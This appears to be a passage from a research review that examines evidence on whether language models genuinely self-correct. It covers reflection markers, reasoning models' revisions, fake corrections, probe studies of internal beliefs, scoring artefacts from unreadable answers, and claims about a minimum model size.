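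More pretraining also means more examples of correction. For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a correction. Training on 198 billion tokens would then include about 2 million tokens from corrections, and training on 4 trillion would include 40 million. We therefore can't tell from a correlation with compute whether the model improved because of longer training or because of more examples of correction.

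One way to separate the effects of data and compute is to compare models of different sizes, because a larger model uses more compute to train on the same text. In Essential AI's tests, larger Qwen2.5 models recovered from errors more often. If the models all trained on similar data, they saw about the same number of corrections, so the number of examples cannot fully explain the difference. But larger models are also better at mathematics, which helps them recover even if they are no better at reflection.

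Ye and colleagues separate the effects of data and compute more cleanly. With the same number of training tokens, adding false starts and corrections to the data raised accuracy on hard problems from 78% to 94%. The priming experiments in section 3 show that a small change in the data can greatly affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Compute alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a model will correct itself.

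But data with corrections does not explain everything either, since Ye's models learned to detect many false starts from correct solutions alone. A model that gets better at recognizing which steps make sense will also get better at detecting those that don't. Detection could therefore improve gradually with general ability, while examples of correction teach the model what to do next and when to do it.

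Running Essential AI's test on Olmo 3 just before and just after mid-training would help settle the question. If recovery after "Wait," is already common before mid-training, the new data mainly taught the model to start checking. If recovery rises sharply along with the model's use of the word, the data probably supplied much of the ability as well.

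## The case that written reflection rarely corrects errors

Skeptics argue that reflective text is a poor guide to whether a model corrects its errors, because it can write "wait", go over its work and reach the same answer. If that usually happens, a study that finds when "wait" appears in training may show only when the model picked up a writing habit. The ability to correct errors could have developed earlier, later or barely at all.

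### Early tests of self-review

In 2023, researchers promoted several well-known methods for improving a model's answers by having it review them. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the model wasn't told which answers were wrong. GPT-4's losses in mathematics were modest (section 1), but GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it to pick another one.

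When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has only five options, so random guessing could produce a similar gain. If a program were told whenever its answer was wrong and then picked at random from the options it hadn't tried, two more guesses would fix half of its errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

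Other reported gains came from unfair comparisons. Three copies of ChatGPT scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which used nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task with a list of required concepts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the request for revision explained the task better than the original prompt had. With a clearer original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revision.

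*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the conclusion, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely next token. However, Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature with a neutral prompt, and both lost accuracy. After two rounds on GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo answered three fewer of the 200 questions correctly, which could easily be chance, while Llama 2 answered 51 fewer correctly.

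Later models did less damage to their answers by reviewing them, but they also gained little. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) let GPT-4o review its answers up to ten times. The number of correct answers rose by about 13 out of 1,273 on a US medical licensing test, but fell by two out of 244 on a Spanish specialist exam and by nine out of 500 on questions about research abstracts. On each test, GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time.

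### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models might do better, since they check their work without being prompted and many were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Kang and colleagues tested eight of them, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model, extracted every candidate answer as described in section 1, and used a program to mark each one right or wrong. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they examined.

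More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text. The models also didn't check their answers more on harder problems. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, gave an average of 9.3 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500 but only 4.0 on the much harder AIME 2025.

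These figures make correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model solves 100 problems, gets 81 right at first and reflects four times on each problem. If it corrects four wrong answers, only 1% of its 400 reflections are corrections, but it has fixed 21% of its 19 initial errors.

The real figures for Qwen3-8B are close to this. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and end the reasoning there.

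| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Final answer right when stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 80.9% |

By either measure, continuing past the first answer removes about a fifth of the errors on average. Whether that counts as "rarely" depends on what the reader cares about. The gain is small given that the continuation makes up 29% of the model's text, but a user who needs the right answer would probably still want it.

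The two measures give different results on individual benchmarks, so neither is exact. On AIME 2024, first and final answers are almost equally accurate, yet stopping early lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, probably because the detector cuts some solutions off before the model has reached its answer. On Olympiad Bench, stopping early gives higher accuracy than the recorded first answers, perhaps because the extraction counts some incomplete answers as wrong. Defenders of reflection have modest evidence from AIME 2025 that rare corrections matter on hard problems. Stopping early lowers accuracy most on that benchmark, by 5.8 points, but the first and final answers differ by only 2.9 points.

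#### The value of confirmation

Even when checking leaves an answer unchanged, it can give more reason to trust that answer, but only if the model confirms right answers more often than wrong ones. A high overall rate of confirmation doesn't show that it does. Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right, and it confirms 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A confirmed answer is then right 81% of the time, barely more than the 80% before checking. If the model confirmed only 30% of its wrong answers, the figure would be 93%.

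#### Corrections before the first answer

The most serious objection is that the method misses anything a model fixes before its first candidate answer (section 1). Qwen3-8B writes about 12,000 tokens on an AIME 2025 problem before that point, which is enough text to include a lot of reflection. So the study shows that models rarely overturn a complete answer, but not how often they fix the steps that lead to one.

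### Training on more reflection

Kang and colleagues examined why models improve when they train on text full of reflection if reflection rarely changes an answer. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made versions with the reasoning cut off after each of the first six candidate answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using 28 million tokens every time.

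Training on the longest version of solutions written by Qwen3-8B gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflections for only 0.3. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, reflections contributed more, 1.15 of 3.8 points.

The researchers suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, since the longest version worked better despite covering only half as many problems. The models could instead have learned to correct themselves before giving a first answer, but their first answers didn't get longer, which counts somewhat against this.

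A second experiment tested corrections directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another in which every candidate answer was right. They trained models on mixes of the two in different proportions and measured how often the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one.

| Share of training solutions with a correction | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong to right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong to right |
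|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The lack of an upward trend is some evidence against the view in section 4 that examples of correction teach correction, at least for examples in a small fine-tuning set. However, even the 0% set could contain many corrections made before the first candidate answer. The experiment therefore shows that adding corrections of complete answers didn't help, but it doesn't show this for corrections in general.

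Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In two models already trained on reasoning traces, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution from reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This suggests that higher accuracy after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of better self-correction. Neither model was trained with zero-RL, however, so the result doesn't settle what happened in R1-Zero.

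### Changes of course within a solution

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the reasoning, including before the first answer. They counted a shift when a solution contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then abandoned its approach for a different one. Most of the solutions came from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 20 points during training with GRPO, on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way.

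Across all three tasks, this model's solutions were right 2.57% of the time when they contained a shift and 16.44% of the time when they didn't. That comparison is badly misleading. About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. The separate results are more informative:

| Model and task | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
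|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

In mathematics, solutions with a shift are clearly worse, partly because models change course more often on problems they find hard. When the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that shifts do harm, because a model has more reason to change course when its solution has already gone wrong. In the bakery problem from section 1, for example, a model has reason to reconsider if it has written 102 instead of the correct 112.

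The researchers also set a stricter test for a true "aha moment". Earlier checkpoints must have mostly failed the problem and rarely changed course on it, and at the current checkpoint, solutions that change course must be more accurate than the average solution. Only 1.79% of samples met all three conditions. We can't infer much from this figure about how often models correct themselves, because the test is for sudden insight, which is much rarer, and excludes any model that already had the habit of changing course.

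Results from these models also provide limited evidence about stronger ones. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 31% to only 35%. The researchers report similar results for DeepSeek-R1, but the 54.3% accuracy they give for it without a shift looks far too low, since a smaller model trained on R1's solutions scored 89.5% on the same benchmark in section 4.

#### Asking a model to reconsider

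The same study found that reconsideration helped when the researchers asked for it. After Qwen2.5-1.5B answered, they queried it again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" and a request to think step by step. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. In total, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

The request helped mainly because the model was weak. The model corrected about two answers for every one it spoiled, but it also started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so its repair rate and damage rate were about the same, at 23%. By the formula in section 1, a model with these rates breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 51%, and one that started at 66% would lose 7 points. Some of the gain may also come from answers that the grading program could read only the second time (see section 6).

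d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report larger gains when the model was uncertain, which they measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The most uncertain fifth of answers benefited most. That is a sensible way to decide when to ask for a second look, because uncertain answers are presumably wrong more often and leave less to spoil. It doesn't show that the model corrects itself more skillfully when it is uncertain. Shifts that the model made unprompted didn't become reliably helpful under uncertainty. In mathematics, solutions with such shifts were still 7 points less accurate than the others, compared with 23 points when the model was more certain.

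### Corrections in words only

A model can announce a correction and then ignore it, which *FoE* ("forest of errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls a fake correction. In the bakery problem, it might write "Wait, 7 × 16 is 112, not 102" and continue with "so 102 − 45 = 57". A count of reflection markers, or even a judge looking for an acknowledged error, could easily credit this as reflection.

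Researchers let Qwen3-8B make an error early in its reasoning, then inserted a prompt that pointed to the error. While still working on its first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time, made a fake correction 32.4% of the time and almost never refused. Once it had moved on to later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving only about 5% for true corrections.

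The model had help detecting the error, so these failures occurred after detection. But the later prompts also came much further from the original mistake, after the model had built more on it, so the decline may come from that distance rather than from any particular weakness in later solutions.

In *FoE*, Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that later solutions do more harm than good. They report that on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong almost three times as often as from wrong to right. This conflicts with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found for the same model on the same competition. Kang and colleagues' result is easier to trust, because they include the many cases in which the answer was right throughout and they checked their extraction with human reviewers. The percentages in *FoE* leave those cases out, so they can't show how often a right answer became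 wrong.

#### Repeating the same mistake

Unlike mathematics problems, much real work has many acceptable answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy a question already in the test.

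The models first produced 59 valid questions out of 256. After each failure, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong and advice for itself, then tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Of the 567 new attempts that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same broad way as before.

The 85% figure leaves out the attempts that succeeded, so it isn't the rate at which reflection failed. Some repetition is also inevitable when one type of failure is common. If the new failures had been random draws from the same mix of types, 74.7% would have matched. Models repeated themselves only about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

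The rise in valid questions doesn't prove self-correction either. The models retried only the questions that had failed, so they couldn't spoil a good one. Answer labels gave the same advantage in the 2023 studies. Overall, about 27% of retries succeeded, compared with 23% of first attempts. Retries did much better than first attempts when models could adapt existing trick questions (44% against 29%), but slightly worse when they had to invent questions (13% against 17%). Asking the models to replace the failed questions, without giving any advice, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

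Reflection could be fluent and still repeat the original error. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in number, wrongly reasoning that it wasn't part of the test. After reflecting, it gave the same justification and proposed the riddle again. However, language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

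### Signs of real uncertainty

If reflection were only a style of writing, it should appear as often when a model has already settled on its answer as when it has not. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* by training probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. They ran the probes at every step of the reasoning to see when the prediction became firm and whether it later changed.

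On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start. In one case, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction for the same option stayed above 90%. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads like a search for an answer that the model has effectively already chosen.

But revisions were less common when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout a solution. In those solutions, 2.0% of steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that revisions occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift is much too strong for a difference of about two to one. Still, the difference is hard to explain if R1 produces these phrases regardless of its internal state. It also fits the finding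 in section 4 that reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 better at placing reflection markers after errors.

The evidence from timing is less clear. A revision that reflects a change of mind should occur close to a jump in the probe's prediction. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump on the easier questions, but this pattern disappeared on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, revisions tended to come before the jump, so writing the revision may have helped to change the answer. These results depended heavily on how large a jump the researchers required and how many steps they allowed between the jump and the revision.

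In one example of a real revision, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print and first favored the answer that was correct for Python 2. Partway through its reasoning, it noted the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. However, the main comparisons measure only whether the model's expected answer changed, so they also count changes from right to wrong, which can involve just as large an internal shift.

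A model can write a phrase such as "wait" without reconsidering anything, and it can change its answer internally without writing one, so its written reasoning should not be taken at face value. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark for moments of apparent insight, treats written reasoning as behavior to measure and does not assume that it faithfully records the model's internal computation.

### Recovery in long tasks

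Most of this evidence comes from short questions and from models that are no longer the strongest. Recovery matters far more when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, because an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The model will succeed in 37% of attempts. Fixing even half of its errors would raise that to 61%, and fixing nine in ten would raise it to 90%.

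The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

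These results don't show how well the models recover from their mistakes. A model can score low on a long task because of poor judgement, missing context or a weak initial idea, as well as a failure to correct mistakes, and it can score high because it made few mistakes. To measure recovery, researchers could extend the injected-error test to long tasks by planting a fault partway through and checking whether it remains in the finished product.

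## Whether small models can correct themselves

If self-correction depended mainly on size, a model below some minimum size could not learn it with any reward or training data. Early studies reported minimum sizes for related abilities. Smaller models have since shown most of those abilities, and some of the original evidence depended on how researchers scored the answers.

### Early claims of a minimum size

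Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a few example questions before each test question. The examples showed either the answers alone or the reasoning as well. Reasoning lowered accuracy for most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and raised it for the largest ones. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

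| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The researchers called this ability emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. A model that can't use a chain of thought could hardly correct one, so self-correction seemed to require a minimum size too.

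Some of the harm to small models probably came from answers that the graders couldn't read. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. On AQuA, an algebra test with five options per question, where random guessing would score 20%, a model with 420 million parameters scored 23.5% without reasoning and 8.3% with it. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to put a score that far below chance, so the model must often have failed to name an option.

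The minimum of 10 billion parameters has not held. Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.8% on GSM8K when Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, while PaLM 540B, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 56.9%. The two prompts differed, but that can't explain much of the gap. More and better training data probably explains most of it, and Wei and colleagues themselves warned that model size is often confounded with other factors, such as training compute.

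*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reported that models need at least 22 billion parameters for what the researchers called moral self-correction. They tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. When the researchers asked the models to avoid stereotypes, the larger ones became less biased. The largest model's bias score fell by 84% when it was given this request and also wrote out some reasoning.

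The request comes before the model answers, so there is no earlier answer to revise and this isn't self-correction as defined in section 1. Bias also grew with model size when the researchers made no request, so the smaller models may have had less of it to remove.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, lowered the minimum size for moral self-correction to 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3, a model of that size with careful safety training, beat even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one of the two bias benchmarks. But they tested nothing between 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and their models came from four different families, so 3.8 billion is only the size of the smallest model that passed. The smaller models failed even when told to answer with the word "they", which suggests that they had trouble following instructions,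 regardless of what they had learned about stereotypes.

### What researchers compare reasoning with

To measure how much a model gains from reasoning, researchers need its accuracy without reasoning. They usually ask for only the final answer, but many models write out their working anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. So they also forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens.

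Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 from a chain of thought when researchers compared it with requesting a bare answer, and 16.0 points when they compared it with forcing one. The model responded at length to 79% of the requests for a bare answer, so the requested-answer baseline already included most of the benefit of reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues then retested the claim that larger models gain more, using eight model series, each from one developer and in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series when answers were requested but only four when they were forced. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. So forcing the answer can change whether larger models appear to gain more, but not in a consistent direction.

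The 2022 result is probably less affected by this problem than most, because Wei and colleagues showed their models examples that gave only the answers. When Ariel and colleagues did the same on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. These findings don't measure self-correction directly. But tests of self-correction have a similar problem, since a model that checks its work in its first answer leaves less for a later review to fix.

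### Changed answers and newly readable answers

When a model revises its response, its score can rise even if its answer has not changed. Most tests use a program to find the final answer in the model's text, and the program marks the response wrong if it can't find one. A model may run out of space before it states its answer, or copy a placeholder such as "<answer>" from the instructions. If the revised text states the correct answer clearly, the score improves.

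Chen and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real changes. They tested Qwen3.5 at 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B, in 29 combinations of model and task. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer up to twice, with instructions to fix any errors or otherwise keep the answer.

Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Questions | First answer | After revision | Effect on the score |
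|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | None |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | −1 |
| 1 | Right | Unreadable | −1 |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| 3 | Unreadable | Right | +3 |

The score rises from 6 to 7, which looks like successful self-correction. But among the six questions with a readable answer both times, the model repaired nothing and spoiled one. The researchers split the total accordingly:

accuracy change = effect of changed answers + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

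The first term counts only questions with readable answers both before and after. In the example, the sum is −10 + 30 − 10 = 10 points.

Real results are similar. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, revision raised the 2B model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Newly readable answers raised it by 10.7 points, while changed answers lowered it by 2.3. The 9B model gained 14.5 points on MMLU, the largest gain among the 29 combinations. Changed answers contributed less than one point of that gain.

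Unreadable answers can also make revision look harmful. With the researchers' original prompts, revised answers were often cut off at the length limit, and the 2B model appeared to lose 21.3 points on GSM8K. After they fixed the prompts and allowed longer answers, the loss was 1.7 points. Some of the harm that other studies attribute to self-correction could have the same cause.

An answer that becomes readable after revision may also have changed in substance. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had written before and after revision, and made each model state its answer using only permitted characters, such as the letters of the options, so that every answer was readable. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total change and the effect of changed answers. The 9B model's gain on MMLU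 shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Some of those 5.3 points could be real correction, or the request to state an answer may have given the model another chance to work it out.

#### Small models change more answers, often for the worse

The next table covers the three tests that all four Qwen models took, including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It gives the share of readable answers that changed and, in brackets, the effect on accuracy in points.

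| Model | ARC | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 17.2% (−4.7) | 19.9% (−2.3) | 4.5% (+1.0) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.5% (−5.3) | 7.4% (−2.3) | 15.5% (−2.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3% (+0.3) | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.3% (−0.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8% (−0.7) | 3.1% (+0.7) | 0.8% (+0.3) |

The two smallest models changed their answers often and usually lost accuracy by doing so. On the half of the ARC questions that the researchers analyzed in most detail, the 0.8B model made 2.6 right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. The larger models changed hardly any answers, and Gemma-4-12B changed none of its readable answers on GSM8K, MMLU or MATH.

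The larger models avoided harm mainly by leaving their answers unchanged, including the wrong ones, so this isn't evidence that they were good at self-correction. There were a few exceptions, such as the 4B model on TriviaQA, which changed 11.4% of its answers and gained 3.0 points.

A small model might do better if it revised only when it was unsure. This works if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough. The "calibration floor" is the minimum separation needed to gain at least one point. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On ARC, the 0.8B model reached 0.65 and needed 0.84. None of the six combinations with the two smallest models reliably cleared the floor. The larger models' confidence sometimes separated answers well enough,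 but they changed so few answers that choosing when to revise could add at most about 3.6 points.

#### How far the result reaches

The contrast between small and large models rests on four models, each a different size. Four models can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the split that best fits a size effect would come up by chance one time in three. Chen and colleagues report this and describe their finding as a difference between these particular models. The Qwen models also ran with compressed weights, which may affect small models more, and with thinking mode off. In thinking mode, they would normally do much of their checking before giving a first answer.

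The wording of the request seems to matter less. When the researchers asked the 4B model to work through the problem again in full, it still changed fewer than 3% of its readable answers on GSM8K and MMLU.

They also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points, but changed answers contributed nothing on balance in any of the five tests. This is weak evidence about large models. Between 22% and 49% of first answers were unreadable, and the calculation of changed answers leaves those questions out. They may well have been the hard ones, where a review could help. The researchers also relied on free access to both models and lost access to Hy3 partway through.

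### Tiny models that check their own steps

The smallest Qwen model in these tests has 800 million parameters, but *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* shows that models with only 4 million can learn to check their work if the task is narrow enough. The researchers trained models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch on multiplication or Sudoku, using symbols instead of ordinary language.

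In multiplication, each step removes one digit from one of the numbers and adds its share to a running total. For the 7 × 16 in the bakery problem, a model could write:

7 × 16 + 0 → 7 × 10 + 42 → 7 × 0 + 112

The model also labels each step as correct or incorrect. If it labels a step incorrect, a simple program discards the step, and the model tries again from the previous line. The model learned to label steps from its own attempts, which a rule-based checker had labeled. This avoids the mismatch described in section 3 between other people's mistakes and the model's own.

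When the tiny model discards a bad step, it starts again without it, whereas a normal language model that has written a wrong number, such as 102, still has that number in its context.

#### How good the checker has to be

The researchers proved that even a poor checker can help. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the checker rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The model keeps a right step with probability μ × (1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ) × e₊. Among the steps it keeps, the share that are right is:

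μ × (1 − e₋) / (μ × (1 − e₋) + (1 − μ) × e₊)

This is higher than μ whenever 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊, or in other words:

e₋ + e₊ < 1

Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the checker rejects 30% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Of all proposed steps, 56% are right and accepted, and 8% are wrong and accepted, so 87.5% of accepted steps are right. Over a five-step problem, the model's chance of success rises from 33% (0.8⁵) to 51% (0.875⁵), even though the checker is often wrong. The model needs about eight attempts on average to complete the five steps.

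To meet the condition, the checker only has to reject wrong steps more often than right ones. In the terms of section 1, its hit rate must exceed its false-alarm rate, so d′ must be above zero. A checker that rejected steps at random would have e₋ + e₊ = 1 and make no difference.

However, the proof assumes that the model has unlimited attempts and that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is as doubtful here as in section 3. The researchers show that if a failed step is more likely to fail again, the checker must reject fewer correct steps for reflection to help. Limiting the number of attempts has a similar effect, because the model uses up an attempt each time the checker rejects a correct step.

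#### What the models learned

The models were trained on numbers of up to eight digits. On the harder problems in that range, checking improved the accuracy of the 4M and 16M models. The 1M models did not reliably benefit, partly because the multiplication model rejected too many correct steps. In Sudoku, the 1M models failed on the harder puzzles with or without checking.

The best 16M model was more accurate at multiplication than DeepSeek-R1, and the best 4M model matched OpenAI's o3-mini at Sudoku. These comparisons favor the small models, which were each trained on a single task, but they show that a model can learn to check its steps without being large.

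Learning to check also improved the first attempts of the 1M and 4M multiplication models, even with checking switched off. The researchers suggest that learning to check gives the models better internal representations of the problem. If so, training on checks can raise accuracy even when the model corrects nothing, which resembles what Kang and colleagues found in section 5.

Letting the model undo earlier steps after several failed attempts also helped in Sudoku, but not in multiplication. A bad Sudoku board usually breaks a rule visibly, such as by having two 7s in the same row. In multiplication, a wrong line such as "7 × 10 + 32" looks normal, and the model can't detect that the 32 should be 42 without going back to the original problem.

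#### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning with GRPO made most of the models more accurate on the kind of problems they had trained on, but it hardly helped with nine- and ten-digit numbers. It also made the multiplication models reject fewer right steps and accept more wrong ones, leaving them no better overall at telling right from wrong. The researchers think the models became more lenient because rejecting right steps wastes attempts, which are limited during training.

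By contrast, Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 (section 4) improved d′ as well as making reflection markers more common. The tiny models had already trained directly on labeled errors, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Whether they checked more often also depended on how varied their attempts were. The 4M multiplication model rarely checked its steps when sampling during GRPO was less random, but did so much more often when it was more random, especially on hard problems.

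### Whether weaker models correct more of their errors

Li reports what looks like the opposite of a minimum size. In the tests from section 1, the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its wrong answers:

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Repaired after one review | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 29.1% | 60.8% |
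| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model might write that 7 × 16 is 102, which it can fix by multiplying again. A strong model gets the multiplication right and is more likely to fail because it misunderstood the question, and checking the arithmetic won't fix that. In line with this, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

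The difference after one review could easily be due to chance. If DeepSeek had repaired eight of its 30 errors instead of five, its rate would have been about the same as GPT-3.5's. The gap after three rounds is too large to dismiss as chance. But the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so some repairs may be lucky new attempts (section 1).

This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The models classified their own errors, and a model that has misread a question may not realize it. A simpler explanation is that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder in general, whatever type of error it makes. A few may have faulty answer keys, as some GSM8K questions do (section 2), and reflection would not then lead to the expected answer. Testing the models on the same wrong solutions would help separate these explanations.

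The paradox also concerns accuracy rather than size, since Li gives no parameter counts. It doesn't mean that weaker models can revise their own work more safely, because the repair rates don't count correct answers that a model changes to wrong ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the smallest models changed many answers and lost accuracy overall.

### Whether the thresholds come from the measurements

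A skill that improves steadily can seem to appear suddenly if the test gives no partial credit. Ariel and colleagues cite *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) for the general argument that apparent jumps can come from the way ability is measured. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. As its accuracy per step rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of problems it solves rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Someone who tested only the final answers might see the jump from 11% to 35% and conclude that the model had suddenly learned to reason.

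Asking only whether revision raises accuracy creates another artificial threshold. For example, three models might each start at 50% accuracy and repair 20% of their wrong answers, but spoil 30%, 20% and 10% of their right ones. Revision would then change their accuracy by −5, 0 and +5 percentage points. A study could report that self-correction emerges in the third model, although all three repair errors equally well and the share of right answers spoiled falls by the same amount from each model to the next.

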